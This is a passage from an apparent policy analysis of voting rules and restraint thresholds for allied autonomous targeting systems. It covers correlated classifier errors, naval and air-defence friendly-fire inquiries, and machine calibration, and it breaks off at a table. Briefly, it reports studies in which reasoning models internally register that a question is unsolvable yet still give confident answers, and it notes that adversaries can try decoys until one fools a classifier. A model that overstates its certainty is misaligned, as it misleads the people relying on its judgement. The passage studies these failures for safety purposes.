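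If one flag is enough to engage, the coalition misses a hostile boat only when all three systems miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so it catches 99.9% of hostile boats. It leaves a harmless boat alone only when all three systems clear it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, so it wrongly engages 14.3% of harmless boats.

| Rule | Hostile boats missed per 1,000 | Harmless boats engaged per 10,000 |
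|---|---|---|
| One system on its own | 100 | 500 |
| All three must agree | 271 | About 1 |
| Two are enough | 28 | 73 |
| One is enough | 1 | 1,426 |

A restraint rule that lets any ally's doubt stop everyone is a unanimity rule. It almost eliminates false engagements but misses 2.7 times as many hostile boats as a single ship would. The last row applies if an exception lets any one ally fire in defence. It also applies if the allies have no common rule, because an error by any of the three systems then puts a fisherman in danger.

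The two-of-three rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single system does. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) restates. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

### A four-member coalition deciding on retaliation

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to an alliance that jointly owns a deterrent and must vote on whether to retaliate. Torgeir Aambø, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, notes that no such alliance exists today. American nuclear weapons in Europe, for example, remain under American control.

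In the model, the coalition announces its voting rule in advance. An adversary is either planning an attack or harmless. Each member receives a yes-or-no signal that combines its evidence with its willingness to retaliate, and votes accordingly. The coalition retaliates if the votes, which may carry different weights, reach a threshold.

Let R be the probability that the coalition retaliates after a real attack. The attacker's expected payoff is (1 − R) × gain − R × cost, where the gain comes from an unanswered attack and the cost from retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if that payoff is positive, which means:

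R < gain/(gain + cost)

With the three systems above, unanimity gives an R of 0.729, which deters only attackers who stand to gain less than about 2.7 times what they would lose from retaliation. The two-of-three rule raises that limit to about 35 times.

Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes of four members, using 14 sets of assumptions about how often each member is right. The first score was roughly the chance that a real attack produces a higher vote total than a false alarm. Equal votes did best, averaging 0.932, but giving slightly more weight to members with better technology did almost as well, at 0.931. A single decider did worst, at 0.719.

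That last figure is too low. Aambø reports that the single decider sometimes scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A member who votes to retaliate more often after real attacks than after false alarms cannot score that low. The published scores match a calculation that omits part of the area under the curve. Including that part raises the single decider's average to about 0.78, which is still the lowest.

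The result also depends on who decides. Aambø always gave the decision to the first member. In one case, that member recognises 50% of attacks and has a 40% false-alarm rate, while the fourth member recognises 90% and has a 5% false-alarm rate. The recognition rate minus the false-alarm rate is 0.85 for the fourth member alone and 0.71 for the best equal vote. A coalition that knows which ally has the best information may therefore do better to follow that ally than to hold an equal vote.

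Aambø used the same subtraction, known as Youden's J, to choose a threshold. When members had equal votes, the best threshold was usually two out of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, despite defining a majority as more than half. On average, the coalition retaliated after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms, excluding one case in which the members were barely better than guessing.

The model assumes that members vote honestly. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) describes a 1998 finding by Feddersen and Pesendorfer that requiring a unanimous jury can increase the chance of convicting an innocent defendant. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains that a juror who reasons this way may let the others' presumed votes outweigh a private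 doubt. Ship B's government could likewise program its system to flag boats more readily, reasoning that B's vote matters only when A and C have both flagged the boat.

Allies may also leave the fighting to each other. In the model in *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026), giving a great power more to gain from fighting strengthens deterrence but also encourages its partners to free-ride. Members in Aambø's model do not have the option to free-ride.

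A vote on retaliation also differs from a decision about one boat because an adversary who knows the coalition's rule can decide not to attack, while a fisherman who has never heard of the rule cannot adapt to it. Aambø's deterrence condition therefore does not help estimate how many fishing boats the coalition would sink under a given rule.

### Giving false engagements more weight

Youden's J gives equal weight to a percentage point of false retaliation and a percentage point of missed retaliation. Changing these weights can change Aambø's result. In the most favourable case, each member recognises 85% of attacks and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Requiring two votes then gives 98.8% correct retaliation and 1.4% false retaliation, while requiring three gives 89.0% correct and 0.05% false. Requiring three votes becomes the better choice once a point of false retaliation has more than about 7.2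 times the weight of a point of missed retaliation. When members recognise only 60% of attacks and have a 20% false-alarm rate, it becomes the better choice above 2.25 times.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine the relative losses with the base rate. In the terms of the cost-based threshold, where F is the loss from a false engagement and M the loss from a missed threat, their weight is:

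w = (F × number of harmless boats)/(M × number of hostile boats)

The best rule minimizes (share of hostile boats missed) + w × (share of harmless boats engaged). Li and Hai prove that raising w never lowers the number of flags the best rule requires. For the three independent systems, requiring one flag is best when w is below about 0.2, requiring two is best from there to about 34, and requiring all three is best above that.

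If F is 90, M is 10 and the ships meet equal numbers of hostile and harmless boats, w is 9 and two flags are best. If F and M stay the same but only one boat in 20 is hostile, as might happen in another strait, w is 171 and unanimity is best. Allies should therefore use different voting rules in different waters, even when their systems and values don't change.

### What one shared cause does

Now suppose 2 of the 5 percentage points of false alarms have a shared cause. All three classifiers might have learned from the same image library, in which every fast boat was hostile. Two in every 100 harmless boats are fast fishing boats, and all three classifiers flag them.

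Each system must still flag 5% of harmless boats overall, so its other false alarms affect three of the remaining 98 boats, or 3.06%. If these are independent, all three systems flag one of those boats by coincidence with probability 0.0306 × 0.0306 × 0.0306, or about 0.000029. The total rate of unanimous false engagements is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000029 = 0.02003

That is about 2%, or 160 times the earlier 0.0125%. A thousand such ships deciding by majority vote would still fire on the two fast fishing boats in every 100. If each navy tested only its own system, it would find the same 5% error rate as before and miss the problem.

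False engagements rise less under the two-of-three rule, from 0.725% to 2.3%. If one flag is enough, they fall from 14.3% to 10.7%, because the mistakes now overlap. Shared misses have the opposite effect, making the one-flag rule worse and unanimity better. If each system misses 10% of hostile boats, and fog makes all three miss the same 4%, the one-flag rule would catch 96.0% of the boats instead of 99.9%, while unanimity would catch 79.1% instead of 72.9%.

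The shared cause also changes which rule is best. With these numbers, unanimity is never the best choice. It does better than the two-of-three rule only when the weight is above about 91, but whenever the weight is above about 43, never firing on the basis of the votes does better than both.

| Situation | Weight | Best rule if errors are independent | Best rule with the shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
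| A missed threat is nine times as bad, equal numbers | 0.11 | One is enough | One is enough |
| A false engagement is nine times as bad, equal numbers | 9 | Two are enough | Two are enough |
| Same losses, four harmless boats per hostile one | 36 | All three | Two are enough |
| Same losses, 19 harmless boats per hostile one | 171 | All three | Never fire on votes alone |

The reason is that the shared cause makes a unanimous vote much weaker evidence that the boat is hostile. If errors are independent, three flags are 5,832 times as likely for a hostile boat as for a harmless one (0.729 divided by 0.000125). With the shared cause, three flags are only 36 times as likely, while exactly two are 91 times as likely, so a split vote is stronger evidence than a unanimous one. Li and Hai show that this can happen when errors are more closely correlated for bad cases than for good ones. Here, it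 depends on assuming that the shared cause always misleads all three systems. If it usually left one of them unaffected, a split vote would be weaker evidence.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

The shared-cause example assumes a substantial overlap in errors, but language models show similar overlaps. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two systems wrongly accept the same false claim. If each has an error rate q and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the joint rate is q² + ρq(1 − q). With q at 0.05, the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39.

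*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same average correlation among nine models from seven developers that judged how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent voters. By the same formula, three such models would count as about 1.7 independent voters.

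Target recognition relies more on image and radar networks, for which the evidence is thinner and mostly civilian. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten kinds of classifier to identify land cover in one farmland scene from reflected light. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 test pixels, about 3% of the total, in each of five runs. Most of these errors confused one particular class with another, which suggests that the data did not contain enough information to separate the two, a problem that no change of software would solve.

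Networks can also learn the same misleading clue. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested two networks on radar images of ten types of military vehicle, one first trained on photographs and the other on radar images. When Shaya trained and tested them on images with the vehicle blanked out, they named the right type 73% and 79% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They had used the ground around each vehicle to identify it. On a separate set of civilian vehicles, the photograph-trained network did better in unfamiliar places when it was shown only the vehicle. Shaya did not measure how often the two networks erred on the same image, so the experiment shows how a shared error could arise but not how common it would be.

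How much different models' errors overlap varies with the task. *HiBug2* (2025) compared the groups of images on which different models performed worst. These groups overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, which locate objects in a picture, but by only 31% among three image classifiers.

### Whether different designs help

Choosing different designs can reduce shared errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined object detectors in a driving simulator. Two versions of the same design, YOLO, made the same errors on about 15.5% of objects, compared with 7.1% for two unrelated designs. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found a smaller benefit when one model checked another's answers on image tasks. When both checks accepted the same share of answers, a different model caught 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, and a second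 run of GPT-6.1 caught 6.

Allies that use different suppliers are less protected against shared errors than they appear. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As allies' systems improve, they may make fewer mistakes overall but have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

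Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but reduced joint errors by only about a tenth, from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, joint errors rose slightly. The models made many individual errors, so much of the overlap would have occurred even if the errors were independent. If each system had a 5% false-alarm rate, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint false alarms by about a quarter, from about 2.0% to 1.5%.

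Allies who compare their systems only in pairs may still underestimate how often all of them will fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were few joint failures.

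Correlated errors can make a vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. In Nagao and Machida's simulator, the best single detector scored 0.588 on a standard measure that counts both missed and false detections. Accepting detections reported by at least two of four detectors raised the score to 0.609, but requiring all five to agree lowered it to 0.410. The measure does not give extra weight to false detections, so it understates the value of unanimity to a navy most concerned about them.

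Li and Hai tested how much a coalition could gain by choosing its voting rule more carefully. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Weighting each type of error by how bad it was, and setting the threshold to match, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also allowing for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77, so most of the gain came from the weighting. However, Li and Hai used weights of no more than 4, and shared false alarms matter more at the much higher weights that apply to boats.

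### Making agreement worth more

People's votes may be more independent than machines' votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But officers watching the same radar screen could be much less independent than forecasters working separately.

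Allies can also use sensors that measure different things. The United States requires two different sources of information, mainly infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before retaliating, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts indicate evolving safeguards for early warning counterstrike posture*. A reflector that makes a fishing boat look larger on radar would not change the boat's image on a thermal camera. But if the boat looks hostile because of its speed and course, both sensors will measure these accurately and both systems may misclassify the boat in the same way.

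Duplicating equipment does not remove this problem, because a single cause can disable the backups too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists these common-cause failures as a significant reason safety systems in nuclear plants are unavailable.

To find shared errors, allies need to run all their systems on the same objects and count the mistakes they make together. If a shared cause affected 2% of harmless boats, testing about 150 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint false alarm. Confirming with the same confidence that the joint false alarm rate is no higher than 0.0125% would take about 24,000 harmless boats with no joint false alarms. Passing that test would still not protect the coalition from a decoy that an opponent introduced afterward.

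## What happened when forces fired or held fire in doubt

The calculations for thresholds and votes assume that someone estimates how likely an attack is and compares the estimate with a limit. Real crews have sometimes skipped that step or worked from wrong information, and official inquiries have reconstructed several such cases. Of the systems involved, only the American Patriot missile system is publicly known to have automated much of the decision, so the other cases bear on autonomous systems mainly by analogy.

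### USS Stark, 1987

During the Iran–Iraq War both countries attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and the American frigate Stark was patrolling there in international waters. On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the Stark. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship did not fire any weapons or launch decoys.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the US Navy (2018) released a redacted copy of the report. The U.S. Naval Institute considers the investigation more authoritative than a parallel congressional inquiry, because Sharp's team cross-examined all the participants while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

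The crew had almost an hour's warning. An American radar plane was tracking the fighter, and another US ship, the Coontz, kept reporting by radio that it was flying a "ship attack profile". At about 8.15 p.m. the captain told the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's combat information centre, to watch the fighter closely. But Iraqi jets had already flown two such profiles that morning, and the watch assumed this one would pass by harmlessly. They prepared to record data for the report they would have to file.

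| Time (p.m.) | Distance in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9.03 | 43 | An operator asks to send the standard warning, and the tactical action officer replies, "No, wait" |
| 9.05 | 32.5 | The jet turns towards the Stark, and nobody in the combat information centre notices |
| 9.07 | Not public | The jet fires its first missile; the officer notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders warnings |
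| 9.08 | 12, according to the ship's radio calls | The jet fires again; the ship sends two warnings, neither in the required wording |
| 9.09 | About 10 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The crew therefore had about four minutes between the operator's request and the first launch. In that time, their rules of engagement required them to ask a potentially hostile aircraft for its identity and intentions, keep asking until they got a satisfactory answer, and take further steps if none came. The rules also stated that American forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

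The Stark's officers never considered firing because they thought the jet was harmless, so the case is not an example of excessive restraint. A crew that puts the chance of an attack at 2 percent will hold fire whether the threshold is 10 percent or 90 percent. The Stark lacked a trigger that forced someone to reconsider the estimate, such as an alarm when an armed aircraft turned towards the ship.

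The ship was also unready to defend itself. The weapons control officer's post was empty when the attack began, and a technician who operated a fire-control radar and the close-in gun had gone to the toilet. The gun stayed in standby throughout. The crew armed the decoy launchers only seconds before the first hit, and never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The captain and the watch officers had different beliefs about the ship's level of readiness.

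Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship against the first hit if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Captain Glenn Brindel admitted deficiencies in the watch but blamed the equipment, writing that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Sharp's findings give him some support, since the automatic tracker for the air search radar was out of order and the close-in gun had intermittently failed one of its tests. However, nobody switched the gun on, and its faults do not explain why.

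Under a strict restraint default for aircraft, an autonomous system would have held fire on the jet, as the crew did. If the default exempted missile defence, the gun could still have engaged the Exocets automatically, though nobody can know whether it would have hit them.

The Iraqi pilot also fired in doubt, because he relied on the ship's location instead of identifying it. According to the results of a joint US-Iraqi inquiry reported by the Los Angeles Times (1987), he felt sure that the target was inside a zone that Iran had declared off-limits to foreign shipping, where Iraq considered any ship hostile. American tracking data put the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone, and Sharp's own figure was 20. The attack therefore involved both a missed threat by the Stark and a false engagement by the pilot. A rule requiring him to identify the ship before firing could have saved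 it.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on the Stark, the United States revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not "have to be shot at before responding". On 3 July 1988, less than 14 months after that attack, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing some 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes. The US Department of Defense published the inquiry with his superiors' comments as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

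The airliner took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. It flew towards the Vincennes while the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. The crew detected it at 47 nautical miles and decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds later. Captain Will Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly the last four of those minutes. General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that Rogers actually had less than one minute to decide.

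Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons control system, recorded an aircraft that climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to. An operator using a separate device picked up one brief reply with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed the device at the airfield and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically. The operator reported an F-14. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else disputed the identification.

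Rogers held fire at first. He told headquarters that he would engage at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, and headquarters agreed. When the aircraft reached that distance, he waited because it was not emitting the radar signals he expected from an attacker.

The delay lasted about a minute and a half, during which the information reaching Rogers got worse. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began to call out that it was losing altitude. It was still climbing, as the petty officer's own screen showed. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking a similar screen in front of him. The large displays Rogers relied on showed an aircraft's position and course but could not show its altitude in real time. He decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of descent.

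Two Navy medical specialists, asked why the testimony differed from the tapes, pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already expect an attack may reject data that do not fit that expectation. A restraint default that only required the crew to wait would have given this error more time to develop. A default that allowed a shot only if the recorded track matched the stated reasons for firing would have exposed the contradiction over altitude at once.

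The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether that would have saved the airliner. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from its true height.

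The crew treated the airliner's silence as stronger evidence than it was. They sent repeated warnings on military and international emergency frequencies, but the investigators found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the crew was addressing. They also aimed a fire-control radar at the airliner. A military pilot might have reacted to that, but commercial aircraft do not normally carry equipment that detects it.

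Even an F-14 would not necessarily have been attacking. Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships in the Gulf challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times. The last confirmed attack on shipping by Iran's air force had been in February, so none of those encounters ended in one. If they were independent and typical, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 2.4 percent of such encounters led to an attack. The encounter on 3 July was not typical, because the ship was already fighting Iranian forces and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. Rogers therefore had good reason to estimate a higher risk, but the crew treated the type of aircraft as proof of the pilot's intention.

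Waiting longer would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been hostile. Intelligence supplied to the ship indicated that an F-14 would have to come within two nautical miles to drop bombs. At 383 knots, the airliner would have taken about 66 seconds to go from nine miles away to two. But before Rogers could learn whether it was hostile, it would have been too close for the ship's main missiles, which were his best defence, and one of the two close-in guns was out of service.

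The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, might have provided the missing check. It was tracking the same aircraft, and its information later helped confirm that the flight was on a normal commercial climb. The two ships could have found the mistake in seconds by comparing altitudes. However, about three minutes before it fired, the Vincennes was ordered to take tactical command of the Sides, so anyone on the Sides with doubts would have had to persuade the crew that had already reached the wrong conclusion. A coalition fallback rule under which a doubt on either ship stopped both from firing might have worked better, provided that someone on the Sides had registered a doubt in time.

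### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Abraham (2026), in *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire*, recalls that American air defences mistakenly shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy fighter during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both times the weapon was Patriot, which engages aircraft as well as missiles. On 23 March it destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April it destroyed an F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles that people have strong reasons to shoot at quickly. It identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

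A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent towards its base happened to fit them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its transponder had lost power, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup method. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air.

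The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in accordance with their rules on self-defence. The board judged that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Of all these incidents, this is the one where holding fire and looking again would most clearly have prevented the deaths. But the crew did not know that, and if the track had been a real missile, the delay might have killed them. In principle, they could also have switched off the battery's radar, which may deprive an anti-radiation missile of the signal it is following but also leaves the battery unable to track anything with that radar.

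In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also found that electronic identification had performed badly and that the batteries shared too little information. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

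As in the school-bus example, the base rate also made mistakes likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its 13 missile alarms would be wrong. There were more chances for error than the sortie count implies, because several batteries could see the same aircraft several times.

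On the Vincennes, the instruments recorded the altitude correctly but people misreported it, whereas in the Tornado's case the crew that fired trusted a machine that was wrong. Giving people the final decision would not by itself have prevented either mistake. In both cases, someone needed a second source of information and a reason to check it.

### Kuwait and the three F-15Es, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command attributed the losses to apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service figures also list the jets as friendly-fire losses, and that Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones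 at the time.

The cause of the misidentification was still not fully public in late September. Valduga adds that, according to experts who analysed images of the incident, a missile from an F/A-18 hit at least one of the jets, though this is a press account and not an official finding. If it is correct, a fighter rather than a ground battery fired at least one of the shots, which would change what investigators need to explain. Nothing public establishes how long the Kuwaitis had to decide, what identification signals they received, or whether automation played any part.

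The case is the closest recent parallel to the coalition problem, because one ally had the weapon and another knew who the aircraft belonged to. If a rule had required every ally to agree before anyone fired, American controllers could have refused, provided the request reached them in time and their tracking was accurate. But Kuwait was under attack, so the defensive exemption in Oktenli's protocol could have let Kuwait authorise the shots alone.

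With Iranian missiles and drones heading for the region, removing the exemption entirely would have been dangerous too. A narrower exemption could allow immediate fire at objects that move like ballistic missiles but require a check with partners before anyone fired at a track that could be a crewed aircraft. This would help only if the system could tell the two apart, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

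Because three jets were lost on one day, the losses may also have shared a cause, such as a missing identification code or a wrong assumption about the direction friendly aircraft would come from. This cannot be confirmed without the investigation's findings.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

An American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected and survived. Central Command gave its first public explanation two days later (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The preliminary assessment attributes the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces. A full investigation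 is under way.

The other published details come from the press. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed American official confirmed that US forces had fired on the jet. Before Central Command gave its explanation, *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a New York Times report that investigators' leading theory was a shot from a second F-16, with an Iranian air-defence missile as the alternative. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything directly hit the aircraft.

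Central Command has not said what the other crew saw, how long they had or what their sensors indicated. No published account attributes the shot to an autonomous system. The only uncrewed American craft mentioned in the reports is a sea drone, which reportedly picked up the pilot. It is therefore too early to judge whether a stricter threshold would have helped. If one American aircraft did fire on another, differences between allies' rules were not the cause, and a coalition fallback rule would not necessarily have applied.

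### The incidents compared

| Incident | Time available | What the instruments indicated | What people did | Likely effect of a restraint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | About four minutes from the request to warn until the first launch | An armed jet approaching | Assumed it was harmless and did not fire | Little, unless the rule also forced an early warning and readied the missile defences |
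| Vincennes | Less than a minute for the captain's decision | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and one stray military code | Reported a descending F-14 and fired | Might have saved the airliner if it required a check of the recorded track |
| Tornado | About a minute | An anti-radiation missile | Trusted the classification and fired | Would probably have saved the aircraft |
| F/A-18 | Unclear | A ballistic missile | Fired | Uncertain, because waiting under a real missile attack is dangerous |
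| F-15Es over Kuwait | Not public | Not public | Shot down three allied jets | Depends on whether the rule exempted defence |
| F-16 near Hormuz | Not public | Not public | An American aircraft targeted another | Cannot be judged yet |

The table contains more false engagements than missed threats, but this does not show that false engagements are more common or that restraint is more valuable. Inquiries follow incidents in which something went wrong, such as when a crew shoots down a harmless aircraft or fails to fire on an attacker, which may then damage the ship. When a crew correctly holds fire, nobody opens an investigation.

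Records from the Gulf in 1988 give rare evidence of those missing cases. American ships issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the month before the Vincennes fired, and only two of them were to airliners. The air traffic centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July. Crews left nearly all of this traffic alone. The figures do not show how often a crew nearly fired and then stopped, so they cannot show how many airliners restraint saved. They also cannot show how many attackers turned back because a ship seemed ready to shoot.

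Even a challenge can cause harm, though such harm is rarely recorded. On 8 June 1988 the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight acknowledged the call, turned as directed and narrowly missed another airliner. The near miss was recorded because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested formally and the American embassy apologised. A rule requiring systems to warn before firing will produce more such calls, and a count of shootings would not include the harm they cause.

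Friendly fire leaves better evidence than attacks on strangers because the victims' own forces know who they were and have a reason to investigate. After an American ship shot down a Navy fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024, a Navy investigation found weak joint training, poor internal checks and a lack of cohesion between units, according to Abraham. The families of fishermen on a sunken boat may have no similar institution to find out what happened. Official inquiries also depend on what each side will share. Fogarty had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor a passenger list, and Crowe concluded that Iran bore the principal responsibility.

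A single dramatic case can also push the rules too far in one direction. The United States responded to the missile attack on the Stark by emphasising early self-defence, and the Vincennes then fired too readily on an airliner. This does not prove that the new rules caused the second disaster, because the gun battle and the false reports might have led the Vincennes to fire under the old ones. But a threshold based on either incident alone would have given too little weight to the danger shown by the other.

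To estimate how often restraint prevents a disaster, navies would have to log every encounter in which a crew or system came near its threshold, including those in which it held fire, and later establish what the object was. Autonomous systems could log these encounters automatically. It is easier to identify a scheduled airliner afterward than a small boat that turned away and disappeared.

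## Whether machines know when they are unsure, and whether people decide better

A doubt threshold would have saved the British Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery in 2003 only if the system had assigned low confidence to its wrong classification of the aircraft. The Patriot crew had the final decision on whether to fire, but that did not prevent the shootdown.

Researchers have tested machine confidence and human review separately, mostly outside the military. Most of the recent results on machines concern language models, which the US military is adopting for planning and decision support. There is much less evidence on the image and radar classifiers that would identify a fast boat.

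### Why a decoy or an unfamiliar boat can get a high score

A classifier with only two labels, "hostile" and "harmless", divides 100 percent between them whatever the sensor detects, so even an unfamiliar object can get a high score.

Suppose a simple classifier gives a boat at 20 knots even odds of being hostile, and multiplies those odds by the same factor for each additional knot. If it gives a boat at 30 knots a 0.93 probability of being hostile, the odds are about 13 to 1. At 40 knots, twice as far above 20, those odds are squared to about 176 to 1, a probability of 0.994. The training data may have contained no boat that fast, in which case it doesn't justify the increase. A racing boat at 40 knots would still exceed the 0.989 that the earlier calculation required for firing without asking a human.

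Modern networks are more complicated but can fail in a similar way. The radar networks that Shaya tested could often identify a vehicle from the surrounding ground alone, so they might confidently mislabel a familiar vehicle on new ground.

A reflector that gives a fishing boat the radar signature of a missile boat raises the classifier's score for that boat, and an opponent can try many such disguises and keep whichever works. If each disguise has an independent 2 percent chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one of 100 will succeed is 87 percent. Tests on ordinary boats would reveal little about how the classifier responds to the successful disguise.

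### Calibration in new conditions

Corrections to a model's confidence made in familiar conditions carry over only partly to new ones. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested a small open language model, Mistral-7B, on data unlike its training examples. When the model's confidence was medium or high, its answers were right much less often than that confidence implied. Temperature scaling, a common correction that uses a single number, removed only part of the gap. A new training method brought confidence close to accuracy.

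Other methods also help without solving the problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. But the method's statistical guarantee does not apply when the test data differ from the calibration data. *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on unfamiliar questions but describes such calibration as still challenging.

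Applying confidence more strictly can also make a system abstain too often. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three models on questions that combine images and text, some of them unanswerable. One method counted any answer with a stated confidence of 3 or lower as an abstention. Under it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone handled 52.8 percent of the unanswerable questions and 66.2 percent of the answerable ones correctly. When several agents worked in sequence, they handled 90.7 percent of the unanswerable questions correctly, but only 46.2 percent of the answerable ones. The researchers chose the cutoff because it worked best on these same tests, so it might work less well on new ones.

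### Language models that should decline to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that called for abstention. In one example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not state the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight.

Making the models larger had almost no effect on how well they abstained. Further training in step-by-step reasoning improved two models' answers to ordinary problems but made them on average 24 percent worse at abstaining than the versions they were built from. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states indicated that a problem was unsolvable, but the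 models failed to decline to answer. A threshold applied only to the final output would miss that signal.

Instructions on when to abstain helped the models in *AbstentionBench*. Small differences between scores mean little, because another language model did the scoring and was right on 88 percent of a sample that people checked.

Newer models vary widely. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight of them on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each model received every question in two forms, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both forms included an option to abstain. The table gives four of the results.

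| Model | Abstained when the right answer was available | Abstained when it was missing |
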